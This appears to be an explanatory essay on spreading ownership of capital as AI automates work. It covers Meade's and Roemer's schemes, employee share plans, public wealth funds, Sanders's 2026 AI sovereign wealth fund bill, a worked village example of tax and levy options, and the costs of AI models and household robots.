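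In what Meade called a property-owning democracy, private individuals would hold the shares, but in much more equal amounts. The government would help small savers to invest. It would also tax gifts and inheritances according to how much the recipient already had, so that a rich person could reduce the tax by dividing a fortune among many poorer heirs. Meade also wanted the state to own shares and use the profits to pay every citizen a "social dividend". He combined the two policies because he doubted that either would go far enough alone.

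In *Agathotopia* (1989), Meade proposed that the state own about half of the country's company shares and receive the income from them, while private managers stayed in charge. He called this "topsy-turvy nationalisation" because it reversed what Britain did when it nationalised its coal mines and railways in the 1940s. The government then took control but compensated the old owners with interest-bearing bonds, so much of the income still went to them.

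The American economist John Roemer proposed that individuals hold shares they cannot sell for money. In *A Future for Socialism* (1994), the government gives every citizen the same number of coupons when they reach adulthood. People can buy shares in large companies only with coupons, and nobody may exchange coupons for cash. Shareholders receive dividends in ordinary money and can swap one company's shares for another's. When they die, the shares go back to the state. Rich people could not buy up poorer people's shares, but shareholders would still have a reason to leave badly run firms.

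Roemer also expected equal ownership to improve politics. Someone who owns a tenth of a polluting company gains far more from weak pollution rules than she loses by breathing dirty air. If everybody owned an equal share, each person would gain only a few dollars from weak rules and would still breathe the dirty air, so fewer people would want to lobby for such rules.

Companies could get round the ban on selling shares by selling their factories and paying out the money as one large dividend, which shareholders short of cash would welcome. The government would have to prevent this, but officials can't easily tell whether a firm is selling a factory to raise cash or because the factory is obsolete.

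### Shares in the firm you work for

Freeman begins with workers owning shares in the firms that employ them. Kelso designed the first employee stock ownership plan in 1956, for a small Californian newspaper company. Under such a plan, a trust acquires shares on the workers' behalf, often with a loan that the company repays, and the workers receive the value of their shares when they leave or retire. By 2015, 15.5 million Americans worked for firms with these or similar plans. The employees owned about a fifth of the firms' value, or roughly $18,000 each.

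There is fairly good evidence that employee ownership does not harm production and may help it. A British study that Freeman cites found that employee share schemes raised output per worker, after the cost of materials, by about 2.5 percent. In four American surveys between 2002 and 2014, 2.3 percent of workers with a stake in their firm had been laid off, compared with 9.9 percent of workers in firms without employee ownership. However, firms choose whether to adopt these plans, and those with the most to gain probably adopt them first. Freeman expects smaller benefits from firms that adopt them only for a tax break.

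Workers' income from shares is modest. Among private-sector workers who held their employer's shares in 2014, the median holding was worth 23 percent of a year's salary. If those shares gained 5 percent a year, the annual gain would equal about 1 percent of salary. Freeman estimates that spreading share ownership and profit-sharing more widely might add about 5 percent to the median income, which would not make up for a large fall in wages.

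Workers who hold their employer's shares also risk losing their job and their savings together. Freeman cites researchers who advise workers to keep no more than 10 to 15 percent of their wealth in their own firm. A more basic problem is that a fully automated firm would have no employees to own shares. Freeman wants governments to act now, while firms still need people to install and run the machines.

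Westlake also wants people to own part of the whole economy through pension and state funds. The management writer Peter Drucker predicted in 1976 that American workers would own at least half of company shares by 1985 through their pension funds. Their share instead settled a little above 35 percent, which was his estimate for the early 1970s. Sweden went further by requiring workers to put 2.5 percent of their pay into investment funds. But people can use pension savings only after they retire, and someone with no pay has nothing to put in. Westlake therefore suggested a national endowment that could pay everyone a yearly dividend, if automation makes a country rich enough.

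### Accounts for each person, or one fund for everybody

Universal basic capital and a public wealth fund could hold shares in the same companies. With $20,000 of shares per person and a 5 percent annual payout, either would give everyone $1,000 a year.

Under universal basic capital, each person owns shares in her own name, so the government would have to tax or seize her property to stop the dividends. She can vote at shareholder meetings and, unless the rules forbid it, choose her investments and sell them. Some people would end up with more than others, whether or not they sold.

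Nobody can squander their part of a fund, because it isn't divided into personal accounts. A newborn gets the same claim as everybody else, whereas personal accounts need another $20,000 for each child. That money could come from taxes or, as in Roemer's scheme, from the shares of people who have died. But a legislature decides how much the fund pays out, and it may spend the money on something else. Norway spends its fund's returns on public services.

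Trammell and Ho rank the ways of sharing income from capital by how much control they give ordinary people:

| Arrangement | What people control |
|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Nothing |
| Universal basic income | Their vote for politicians, who can tax and regulate firms at home |
| Public wealth fund | The same, and indirectly the state's votes as a shareholder |
| Universal basic capital | Their own votes as shareholders |
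| Universal basic capital with off switches | Particular machines, which they can direct, shut down or even destroy |

The middle of the ranking is less certain. A million people with a few shares each will seldom agree on how to vote, so a fund that actively used its votes for the public could have more influence over a company than they would. Shares can also come without votes.

Trammell and Ho concede that the off switch might sound cartoonish and could be very dangerous if badly designed. They include it because workers today can hurt an employer by refusing to work, while people who live on dividends have no similar power. A switch would let those people stop some of the machines. Like a strike, this would work only if many people joined in, and they would lose their income from those machines. A hacker who gained control of the switches could halt much of the economy.

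Either form of shareholding has an advantage over a basic income if companies move abroad, because a shareholder is entitled to dividends wherever the company operates. The new host country could still tax the profits first.

Trammell and Ho argue for giving people shares instead of cash partly because people given cash might save too little, and partly because a large fund has lower costs. They also suggest that widespread ownership may protect everybody from the political power of a few owners. Individuals would buy too few voting shares, because each buyer would pay the full price while most of this protection went to other people. Trammell and Ho compare this with the American founders' argument that widespread gun ownership would protect people who had no gun.

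These reasons support different designs. Bad saving decisions justify accounts that people can't sell, and the lower costs of scale justify a single fund. But the worry about power counts against a single fund, because whoever controlled it would have the power that the wealthy owners used to have.

### What the shares would cost

A basic income can start as soon as the taxes come in, but a fund has to acquire shares first. To pay every American adult $1,000 a month out of a 5 percent return, it would need $240,000 per adult, or about $65 trillion, roughly twice the country's yearly income. If the government spent 5 percent of national income on shares every year and reinvested the dividends, it would reach that sum in about 23 years, assuming the economy didn't grow. Until then, citizens would pay taxes for the fund and receive nothing from it. After that, the fund could pay them without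 any further tax.

Waiting could make the shares more expensive. If investors become convinced that AI companies will earn enormous profits, they will bid up the share prices until a new buyer can expect only an ordinary return. Early buyers gain from that rise, but they also take the risk that the profits never come.

Norway could build its fund because it had oil to sell. In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Prospect, 2026), Zuckerman puts the fund at more than $2 trillion, or over $390,000 per citizen. Matching that for every American would take more than $130 trillion. The US government has no comparable surplus, and Zuckerman notes that economists on the left and right have warned that it would have to borrow to buy shares. Like Albus's fund, it would then keep only the small margin between its returns and the interest it owed.

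### Half of every large AI company

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, would avoid the cost by taking the shares. He introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate on 18 June. It would tax any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI, and the company would pay the tax in new shares. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100 to the U.S. Treasury, which would then own half of it. The bill covers AI data centres, chips and advanced robots as well as large AI models. Companies with other lines of business would have to split off their AI business within 90 days, according to Thomson Reuters.

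The Treasury would receive half of each class of share, so founders could not keep control through special shares with extra votes. Half the votes would let the Treasury block a decision but not force one through. Seven commissioners, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would cast the Treasury's votes and choose representatives for company boards. No more than four could belong to one party, and none could own shares in an AI company.

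In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders estimates that the fund could pay every American more than $1,000 a year. The payments would total 5 percent of $7 trillion, or $350 billion, divided among about 340 million people. That total is about a ninth of the cost of a basic income of $1,000 a month for adults.

Finding $350 billion in cash would be hard. The bill does not require the fund to sell shares to make its payments, and Sanders expects the money to come from dividends. Since private shareholders would own the other half, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year for the fund to receive $350 billion. A blogger who writes as Cameron points out in *Silicon Valley Socialism* (2026) that technology companies pay very small dividends and reinvest most of their profits. They could pay more, but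 they would then grow more slowly. Sanders acknowledged that many AI firms are not yet profitable, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026).

The bill would also make it expensive for companies to raise money, because it taxes later share issues at the same rate. Suppose the Treasury and private investors each own half of a company worth $100 billion, and the company sells $10 billion of new shares to build a data centre. It must also give the Treasury an equal number of new shares for free. If the data centre is worth exactly what it cost, the existing private investors' stake falls from $50 billion to $45 billion. They would break even only if the data centre were worth $20 billion, twice what it cost. Large, profitable companies could borrow or reinvest their profits instead, but younger ones that depend on selling shares would struggle.

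Taking the state's stake only from existing shares would do less damage, because the data centres and programs behind those shares already exist. But that holds only if investors believe the government will never do it again.

Roll Call considered the bill unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. It will lapse in January 2027, when the current Congress ends, and Sanders would then have to introduce it again.

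### Smaller stakes

In April 2026, OpenAI published policy ideas that included a public wealth fund, faster help for people who lose their jobs and quicker building of power lines, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the fund would hold long-term investments in AI companies and the wider economy, and that OpenAI concedes in its paper that the gains from AI could end up with a few firms like itself. On the web page for *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI calls the ideas "early and exploratory". It had received more than 400 responses by June.

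A month later, OpenAI was in early talks about giving the government shares, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026). Cameron cites a later press report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had privately rejected such a plan. Even if OpenAI were worth $1 trillion, a 5 percent stake would be worth $50 billion, and a 5 percent payout on that stake would give each American about $7 a year.

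President Trump ordered officials in 2025 to draft plans for a national wealth fund, and in June 2026 he said the public could become a partner in AI companies. He has no detailed plan yet. When TIME asked him in October about taking a national stake, he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that." His government already holds shares in Intel, US Steel and other firms. It got the Intel stake in exchange for subsidies, most of which had already been promised to the company.

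British MP Liam Byrne wants the public to receive shares in exchange for what it provides to companies. In *A Piece of the Machine* (2026), he proposes expanding the UK's Sovereign AI Fund into a National AI Dividend Fund, which would take a share of the gains when public money, infrastructure or data helped a private company. For example, some data centres face a wait until 2033 for an electricity connection. A company that could connect in 2028 would gain five years of income and might willingly give up some shares for that. Because the government would be charging for something scarce, it would collect part of the economic rent and take little of the normal return.

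Byrne also hopes the fund would make people less hostile to AI. He cites a May 2026 poll in which 65 percent of the British public expected the economic benefits to go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies, and 7 percent expected society to share them fairly. The fund is one MP's proposal, and the amount it raised would depend on how much companies would pay to move up the queue.

Trump Accounts, the only scheme of this kind already running across the United States, are universal basic capital for children on a very small scale. For each child born from 2025 to 2028, the government puts $1,000 into funds that track American share prices. Parents and donors can add more, as SpaceX and the Dells have promised to do. At 5 percent a year after inflation, $1,000 grows to about $2,400 by the time the child is 18, enough to pay $120 a year.

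### One industry and one shareholder

Norway's fund buys shares in thousands of companies around the world so that the country depends less on oil. Sanders's fund would be invested entirely in one American industry. His office says that the companies would bear the losses if their value fell. The Treasury would have paid nothing for its shares, but payments to the public would depend on their value, so if the fund lost half its value, a payment of $1,000 a year would fall to $500.

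Owning AI companies can still be sensible for people who live on wages. If AI takes over their work, the companies will probably be worth much more and pay higher dividends as wages fall. If AI disappoints, the shares will do badly but most people will still have jobs. A fund that owned every kind of company would be safer from year to year but would insure workers less well against automation. The insurance works only if the fund owns the firms that profit from automation, and in Growiec and colleagues' model the income eventually goes to the owners of hardware. Sanders's bill covers data centres, chips and robots, but a fund of American companies would miss the profits if foreign firms made most of the robots.

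The state would also regulate the companies it partly owned. Cameron argues that a government can't use its shares both to restrain AI companies and to make money for the public for long. Sanders wants the power to slow AI down, and his bill protects board representatives who act against a company's financial interests. If they did so often, the shares would be worth much less than $7 trillion.

Other critics fear that the government would protect AI companies too much. Donald Kimball, in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies* (2026), objects that it would have reason never to let them fail. The bill forbids using the fund for bailouts, but Congress could still rescue a company with other money, and voters whose payments depended on AI shares might want it to. Zuckerman suspects that a public stake would mainly shield AI companies from regulation and competition. The American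 Action Forum, a conservative research group, adds that government representatives on every AI company's board could lead the companies to coordinate. The bill prohibits this, but the representatives would all pursue the same official goals.

Meade proposed that the government take the income from its shares and leave the votes with private shareholders, so that officials could not use the shares to favour particular firms. But the government would still want high profits, and a few private owners would still decide what the machines did.

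## One economy under four arrangements: a worked example

In an imaginary village of 100 households, machines do all the work and nobody earns a wage. The machines are worth 10,000 (all amounts are in thousands of dollars) and earn 10 percent a year after repairs and wear, so the village has an income of 1,000. Ten households own machines worth 900 each, and the other ninety own 11.1 each. If the government does nothing, each of the ten has an income of 90 ($90,000) a year and each of the ninety has 1.1.

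### The first year

Under a basic income, the government takes 40 percent of everyone's capital income, which raises 400, and pays 4 to each household. Each of the ten keeps 54 of its 90 and receives 4, for a total of 58. Each of the ninety keeps 0.7 and receives 4, for a total of 4.7.

The government takes 40 percent of everyone's capital, once, and distributes it equally as shares. The levy collects 4,000, so each household gets shares worth 40. Each of the ten now owns 540 + 40 = 580 and earns 58. Each of the ninety owns 6.7 + 40 = 46.7 and earns 4.7.

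Incomes are the same under the tax and the levy because the machines earn 10 percent whoever owns them, so 40 percent of the machines earn as much as a 40 percent tax on all the machines' earnings collects. But the ten still own 90 percent of the capital under the tax and only 58 percent after the levy. If only the ten paid the levy, raising the same 4,000 would take 44 percent of their capital, and incomes would be 54 for each of the ten and 5.1 for each of the ninety.

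The government could also spend the 4,000 on a personal machine worth 40 for each household. Small owners may get less out of a machine than the owner of a large fleet would, so suppose these machines earn 5 percent. Each household then makes 2 from its machine, and incomes are 56 and 2.7. The village's total income falls from 1,000 to 800. The ninety are still better off than with no policy, as they would be at any return above about 1.1 percent.

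### Thirty years later

Since the rich tend to save more, suppose each of the ten saves half its income every year and buys more machines, while the ninety spend everything they receive. The new machines also earn 10 percent, because under full automation they need no workers. After thirty years of saving, yearly incomes look like this:

| Arrangement | First year: each of the ten | First year: each of the ninety | After 30 years: each of the ten | After 30 years: each of the ninety | The ten's share of capital after 30 years |
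|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 90 | 1.1 | 389 | 1.1 | 97% |
| 40% tax, paid out equally | 58 | 4.7 | 149 | 10.4 | 96% |
| One-off levy, equal shares | 58 | 4.7 | 251 | 4.7 | 86% |
| One-off levy, personal machines | 56 | 2.7 | 242 | 2.7 | 85% |
| One-off levy, public fund that reinvests half | 56 | 2.7 | 254 | 9.3 | 58% |

With equal shares, each of the ten saves half of a 10 percent return, so its capital and income grow 5 percent a year. Over thirty years, 58 grows to 58 × 1.05³⁰, or 251. The ninety spend their dividends and buy no more shares, so they still earn 4.7.

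The tax slows the growth of the ten's incomes. When one of them adds 100 of capital, it earns 10 more, pays 4 of that in tax and gets 0.4 back through a larger payment, which leaves 6.4. Each saves half its income, so its income grows by half of 6.4 percent, or 3.2 percent, a year. Over 30 years it rises from 58 to 149 (58 × 1.032³⁰). The payment to every household rises from 4 to 9.7 over the same period, because the new machines are taxed too.

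The one-off grant falls behind because it gives the ninety part of the machines that exist on one day and nothing from the machines the ten build afterwards. The tax slows the village's growth because the ten reinvest less. Total income after thirty years is 2,425, about 17 percent lower than with equal shares, but the ninety receive more than twice as much.

Growiec and colleagues argue that grants of capital need no adjustment over time because they are tied to the growing capital stock. This is wrong in the village, where capital almost triples while the ninety's dividends stay the same. It would be right if companies did the saving. If every company paid out half its profit and reinvested the rest, everybody's shares would grow 5 percent a year. The ninety would live on 2.3 in the first year and 10.1 after thirty years. That is nearly as much as the tax would give them by then, but they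 would have less to live on in the meantime.

The government could also repeat the levy. A second 40 percent levy after thirty years would raise the ninety's income from 4.7 to 14.5 and cut the ten's from 251 to 162. If the ten expected it, they might save less. Trammell and Patel suggest taxing large inheritances and subsidising small ones, which would work like a levy once a generation. They think this would reduce saving by less than other taxes on capital would, because people care less about what their heirs receive than about their own future spending, and because roughly half of what people leave is money they didn't live long enough to spend.

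They also mention a minimum spending rate, like the one American law sets for foundations. If the ten had to spend their whole income once the shares were granted, incomes would stay at 58 and 4.7 forever. That would stop the gap from growing, but it wouldn't raise the ninety's incomes.

### If the tax ends or the machines leave

If the government repeals the tax after thirty years, each of the ninety drops from 10.4 to 1.1 at once, and each of the ten rises from 149 to 233. The ninety own no more than they did at the start. With shares, each of them would still have 4.7.

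How long the tax must last to be worth more to the ninety than equal shares depends on how far ahead they look. Over the first thirty years, equal shares would bring each of them 140 in total. The tax would bring each of them 131 if a later government repealed it after 20 years, and 145 if it lasted 22. So over that period the basic income is the better deal only if people expect it to last more than 20 years. The shares would also go on paying after the thirty years.

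The tax also has to reach new machines. If the ten put all their new savings into machines abroad, where the village couldn't tax them, the payment would stay at 4 and the ninety would have 4.7, just as with shares. The ninety would have less if the ten also stopped replacing worn-out machines at home. Trammell and Patel expect investors to move capital by sending new investment elsewhere, and to do so faster when returns are high. In their example, an investor starts with equal amounts in two countries and puts all new investment into the one with the lower tax. It takes about a decade for the low-tax country to have twice as much capital as the other at a 5 percent return, and less than a year at 100 percent.

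A fall in the ten's saving rate would matter less. If the tax led them to save 40 percent of their income instead of 50 percent, the ninety would still receive 8.8 after thirty years. The ninety would do better than with shares unless the ten stopped saving altogether.

### A fund that saves for everyone

The government could put the 4,000 in a public fund instead of handing it out. The fund pays out half its return and reinvests the rest. In the first year it earns 400 and pays each household 2, so each of the ninety has 2.7, the same as with the low-earning personal machines. The fund then grows 5 percent a year, as fast as the ten's own capital. After thirty years it pays each household 8.6, and each of the ninety has 9.3.

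The fund pays less than equal shares would until year 16, and the total the ninety have received from it doesn't catch up until year 27. The fund overtakes the tax-funded payment in year 38. People who are already old when the fund starts would do better with equal shares.

The fund also leaves the village richer than any other arrangement, with a total income of 4,246 after thirty years, because the fund and the ten both save, while the tax-funded payment goes to households that spend it. If the government stopped the fund's payments, though, the ninety would be left with 0.7, less than the 1.1 they started with, since the levy took 40 percent of their small holdings.

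Sanders's bill in the U.S. Senate would work much like this fund. It would pay out 5 percent a year, half the return if the companies earned 10 percent. The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders expects the payout to be $1,000 a person at first, and with a 10 percent return it would grow to about $4,300 in thirty years. The bill would also take half of any new AI company once its sales were large enough, so the fund would gain from some of the machines that owners built later.

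### The inequality formula

Growiec and colleagues have a formula for what a tax on capital does to inequality. They measure inequality by the variance, the average squared distance from the mean, after dividing every income by the average so that general growth doesn't affect the result. When all income comes from capital and the government pays the tax out equally,

variance of income = (1 − t)² × variance of capital income

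where t is the tax rate. The full version also allows for capital that foreigners or AI systems own, which is zero in the village.

Without a tax, the ten are 80 above the average income of 10, and the ninety are 8.9 below it. The variance is (10 × 80² + 90 × 8.9²) / 100 = 711, or 7.1 after dividing by the square of the average. The 40 percent tax shrinks the gaps to 48 and 5.3. Because the variance depends on the squares of the gaps, it falls by 64 percent (1 − 0.6²), from 7.1 to 2.6. At a tax rate of 100 percent, everyone would have 10, as if they owned equal shares of everything. The ten would still hold the machines, but they would have no reason to buy more.

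The formula for the tax also holds in later years, but the variance before tax rises as the ten accumulate capital. After thirty years the variance of capital income is 8.2, and the tax reduces it to 36 percent of that, or 2.9. With equal shares there is no yearly tax to reduce the variance, and it rises from 2.6 to 6.4. Growiec and colleagues say that shares and a taxed payment leave incomes distributed in the same way. They get this result by assuming that inequality in capital stays constant unless policy changes it, which can't be true for long if some households save and others don't.

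### Why a simulation prefers wealth taxes

The taxes rank differently in a computer model of a much larger economy. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) follows 2,000 households that earn both wages and income from capital, some with persistently better returns than others. With no government, the Gini coefficient for wealth settles at about 0.63. A 30 percent income tax that pays for a basic income lowers it only to 0.58, while a 2 percent annual wealth tax lowers it to 0.15.

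Much of the disagreement comes from measuring wealth. Under the 40 percent tax and equal payment, the village's Gini coefficient for wealth rises from 0.80 to 0.86 over the thirty years, so the policy would look like a failure by that measure. But the Gini coefficient for income falls from 0.80 to 0.52. Income is the better measure of whether the ninety can pay their bills, while wealth is more useful for judging the power of the ten. Trammell and Patel make a similar point about a flat consumption tax that the government pays out equally. Ownership still concentrates, and in the long run a few people own everything. To keep ownership spread, they want a tax that takes a larger fraction of larger fortunes.

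Wossnig's wealth tax is flat, though, and a flat wealth tax would not reduce wealth inequality in the village either. If all capital earns 10 percent, a 4 percent tax on wealth collects the same amount as a 40 percent tax on capital income, and it takes the same fraction of everybody's wealth. In the simulation, the wealth tax reduces inequality largely because people without fortunes keep buying shares out of their wages while the tax shrinks the old fortunes. The effect would probably be much weaker once wages had disappeared.

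The state in the simulation also keeps the shares it collects, and ends up with a fund worth five to seven years of national output. That makes the wealth tax more like the village's public fund than a basic income. Wossnig warns that the effect is an upper bound, because the state takes the shares at book value without depressing prices. The results depend heavily on how much returns differ. With no tax, the Gini coefficient for wealth is 0.44 when the typical spread in returns is 3 percentage points and 0.75 when it is 7.

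The village assumes that the ten live there. Wossnig also models a country whose AI belongs to a foreign company, which charges it licence fees worth about 13 percent of output. Corporate tax misses the fees because firms deduct them as a cost, and a tax on residents' wealth can't reach a foreign owner. The company uses the money to buy up local capital until it owns 69 percent. That figure assumes the company spends all its fees on local assets, and it would own none if it took them home as goods. Two taxes reduce its share:

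| Policy | Foreign share of capital | Wealth Gini | Government's net worth, in years of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tax on the fees | 69% | 0.54 | 0.9 |
| 10% levy on AI revenue, which the state keeps | 51% | 0.54 | 2.8 |
| 30% tax on the fees, paid out to residents | 40% | 0.51 | 0.9 |

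## Can small owners' machines compete with large ones?

In the village, a household's own machine earned 5 percent a year and the rich owners' machines earned 10 percent. The real gap could be wider, or there could be none. Competition would hold down the rent on a robot no matter who owned it, so small owners can keep up only if their machines work about as cheaply and as well as a large firm's.

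### Who should own the café?

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no central office could run an economy well, because millions of people each hold a little of the knowledge it would need, much of it hard to put into words. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, apply this idea to the ownership of shops and machines. In their example, a café manager works to learn what her neighbourhood likes to eat. If a chain's headquarters owns the ovens and she falls out with it, what she has learned earns her nothing, so she has less reason to learn it. If she owns the ovens, she can carry on alone. An asset should therefore belong to the person whose knowledge makes it useful, if she can't pass that knowledge on.

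AI makes more local knowledge transferable. For example, software can work out what a café's customers like from its sales records, and the chain's headquarters can keep a copy of the results. If running all the cafés together then produces enough extra value, it makes sense for headquarters to own their ovens too.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig calculate how much is enough. The coordination multiplier, λ, is how many times more valuable a manager's effort becomes when headquarters directs all the cafés together. Local autonomy, α, is the fraction of her effort's value that she could still get without headquarters. Say an extra hour of her effort is worth $60 when she works with headquarters using only her own café, and α is 0.2. The bargaining rule in the model gives her a sixth of that value, plus half of whatever she could earn alone. If she owns the café, she receives $10 + $6 = $16. If headquarters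 owns everything, she has nothing to fall back on and receives $10 × λ. (She also gets a share of what the whole chain produces together, which is the same either way.) Central ownership gives her the stronger incentive when λ is above 1.6, or in general when

λ > 1 + 3α

Headquarters also has to be able to use what it knows. If there are N cafés and it can keep track of only K of them, the condition becomes

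λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With 100 cafés and the same α, central ownership by a headquarters that could follow only 10 of them would be better if coordination multiplied the value of effort by more than 12. If AI let the headquarters follow all 100, a multiplier of just over 1.2 would be enough. Central ownership could also be better with smaller multipliers.

A warehouse robot is worth little without the other robots and the schedule they follow, so α is close to zero and almost any gain from coordination favours the firm. A robot that tidies one family's house gains much less from working with the robot next door, and the family knows how it likes things done. This is another reason to own a robot for housework rather than to hire it out.

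In the model, local ownership helps by giving people a reason to make an effort. If machines did everything, there would be no café manager to motivate, and this advantage would disappear. The result also concerns control, not income. A company that owned every robot in the country could belong to everyone in equal shares.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect some decisions to stay local, though in a shrinking part of the economy. People still read faces better than machines do and cope better with rare cases. A rover on Mars has to make decisions on board because a signal takes at least four minutes to travel to Earth and back.

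### Evidence from shops

The early evidence comes mostly from retailing. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system at headquarters to tell each store when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers came to decide what each store stocked. The share of retail spending that went to American retailers with fewer than 100 employees fell from more than half in 1982 to about a quarter in 2017. The share of the four largest retailers rose from under 15 percent in the 1970s to over 40 percent. Firms that invest heavily in information technology have grown larger in other industries too.

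Nearly all of this happened before modern AI. Big chains also gained from bulk buying and cheap imports, so computers may explain only part of the change. But small shops lost ground even though they could buy computers too.

In a reply, *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, the economist Avi Goldfarb points out that knowledge can also flow from headquarters to local owners. In a franchise, headquarters often has the hard-to-copy skills, such as marketing and managing suppliers, while much of the local outlet's work is already written down in a manual. AI could give a restaurant owner the demand forecasts and stock planning that only a large company could once afford. He cites an experiment in which individuals using AI did as well on an innovation task as teams without it. Online platforms such as Shopify already handle payments and logistics for small sellers, who still make their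 own business decisions.

Goldfarb's argument is strongest for people who run a business and have some judgement to add. It offers less to a household that only owns a machine, because an AI system that could run one restaurant for its owner could run ten thousand for a chain. He is also optimistic only if several companies keep offering competing models.

In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) ask why one big firm doesn't produce everything. The usual answers are that managers can't keep track of a huge organisation, and that employees shirk and are slow to share what they know. Hadfield and Koh think these limits come from human nature. AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, could exchange information almost instantly, and their designers could try to remove any tendency to shirk. A large firm would also collect more data from its agents' work and could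 copy each improvement to all of them. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Chen, Elliott and Koh in which falling coordination costs cause a sudden shift from many specialised firms to a few giants that each operate in many industries.

A firm still has reason not to put one system in charge of everything, because if every agent is a copy, they all make the same mistake at once. Hadfield and Koh point to the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading probably worsened a fall that briefly wiped about $1 trillion off share prices. Households would avoid this risk only if they used different systems. If millions of families bought the same robot, all those robots would have the same flaws.

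### Intelligence to own or to rent

A household robot needs an AI model to direct it, so if only one or two companies could supply a good model, they could raise the price its owner pays.

A natural monopoly is an industry that one firm can supply more cheaply than two, such as rail service between two towns. AI looks similar, since training a model costs a great deal and answering one more question costs very little. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, concluded that the most capable models would tend towards natural monopoly.

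Goldstein and Salib (2026) disagree in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, arguing that training costs are small compared with the size of the market. A model might cost $1 billion to train and $5 billion to run for all its users, while OpenAI's revenue for 2025 was expected to exceed $13 billion. Rivals can also catch up cheaply. OpenAI spent over $100 million training GPT-4, the best model of 2023. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a better one, V3, and put its training cost at just over $5 million, although that figure excludes the cost of the research behind it.

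Goldstein and Salib expect this to last for two reasons. The cost of training a model to a given standard has been halving about every eight months. And because doubling a model's performance takes many times more computing power, a company that spends far less than the leader ends up only a little behind.

Some of these followers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so that anyone can download and run them. According to Goldstein and Salib, such open-weight models consistently match what the best models could do about six months earlier. A model that is six months out of date should be good enough for cooking dinner, but it may not be when the household's agent has to bargain with a company's better one.

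Companies can also run more agents. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) reports research in which adding agents improved performance on complex tasks, with bigger gains on harder ones. The gains can shrink quickly when the agents are all alike. But even one cheap agent that compares prices and spots misleading offers would help a shopper who has none.

Free weights don't remove the need for hardware. Goldstein and Salib set aside the markets for chips, cloud computing and electricity, so their conclusion covers only the models. Sharp and colleagues note that once anyone can download a model, computing power and the skill to set it up are still scarce, and richer users have more of both. This agrees with Growiec and colleagues' forecast that income will end up with the owners of hardware.

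Renting AI has become very cheap. The lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games has been falling about 13-fold a year, according to work by the research group Epoch AI reported in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026). In January 2025, scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science cost 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost four hundredths of a cent. The cost falls 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new, and 4.7-fold a year two years later.

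Falling prices for hosted models, which run in a company's data centre, make it hard to recover the cost of a home computer bought to run AI. A family might have to choose between spending $2,000 on a computer for an open-weight model and paying $100 a month for a hosted one. If the hosted model's price falls steadily at 13-fold a year, it will be about $8 a month after a year, and the family will never pay more than about $470 in total. Even at 4.7-fold a year, the total stays below $800.

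The family's computer would become more useful too, as newer open-weight models did more on the same chips. But Tabarrok (2026) argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that open-weight models threaten the leading companies less than they seem to, because those companies' prices are falling. The main benefits of owning the computer would be privacy and protection against losing the service.

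Roodman and Bye warn that test scores are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in practice. Nils Lehr, commenting on their article, suggested that part of the fall in prices reflects investors covering AI companies' losses. If so, prices could stop falling or even rise when investors want their money back.

### The price of an hour's work

Households can now order a humanoid robot, but it can't yet do the housework alone. NEO, made by the company 1X, is about 1.68 metres tall, weighs 30 kilograms and has soft covers so that it can work near people. Hale (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Price 2026*, gives its price as $20,000, or $499 a month, so buying one costs about forty months' rent. In October an operator wearing a virtual-reality headset still controlled it, according to Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026). Vargas (2026), in *Home robots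 can already walk*, is impressed by its hands, which can sense touch and control their grip, but thinks it needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores. For now, someone has to be paid to do the housework remotely through the robot.

Companies are not far ahead of households in using humanoid robots. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) reports that Agility Robotics, which has the longest commercial record with humanoids, took in $174,362 in the first half of 2026 and sold no robots. It had three robots at its flagship customer. The founder of another robotics firm estimated that about 20,000 humanoids were installed worldwide last year, but that only a few thousand are really working and most of the rest were bought for entertainment. Agility has a $300 million order for 1,000 robots from a single buyer with ties to the company. That is $300,000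 each, fifteen times the price of a NEO, though it may include software and service. If industrial robots stay that expensive, households may never own the same kind of robot as factories.

Nobody can yet compare a household's robot with a fleet's on real results, but we can calculate what each would cost if robots worked unaided. In this example, a $20,000 robot wears out after 16,000 hours of work or becomes obsolete after five years, whichever comes first. Its owner needs a 10 percent annual return on the purchase price, and repairs and electricity cost 54 cents an hour. A family uses the robot for two hours a day and a company for sixteen.

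| | Family's robot | Company's robot |
|---|---|---|
| Hours worked per year | 730 | 5,840 |
| Years in service | 5 | 2.7 |
| Wear, per hour | $5.48 | $1.25 |
| Normal return, per hour | $2.74 | $0.34 |
| Repairs and electricity, per hour | $0.54 | $0.54 |
| **Total per hour** | **$8.76** | **$2.13** |

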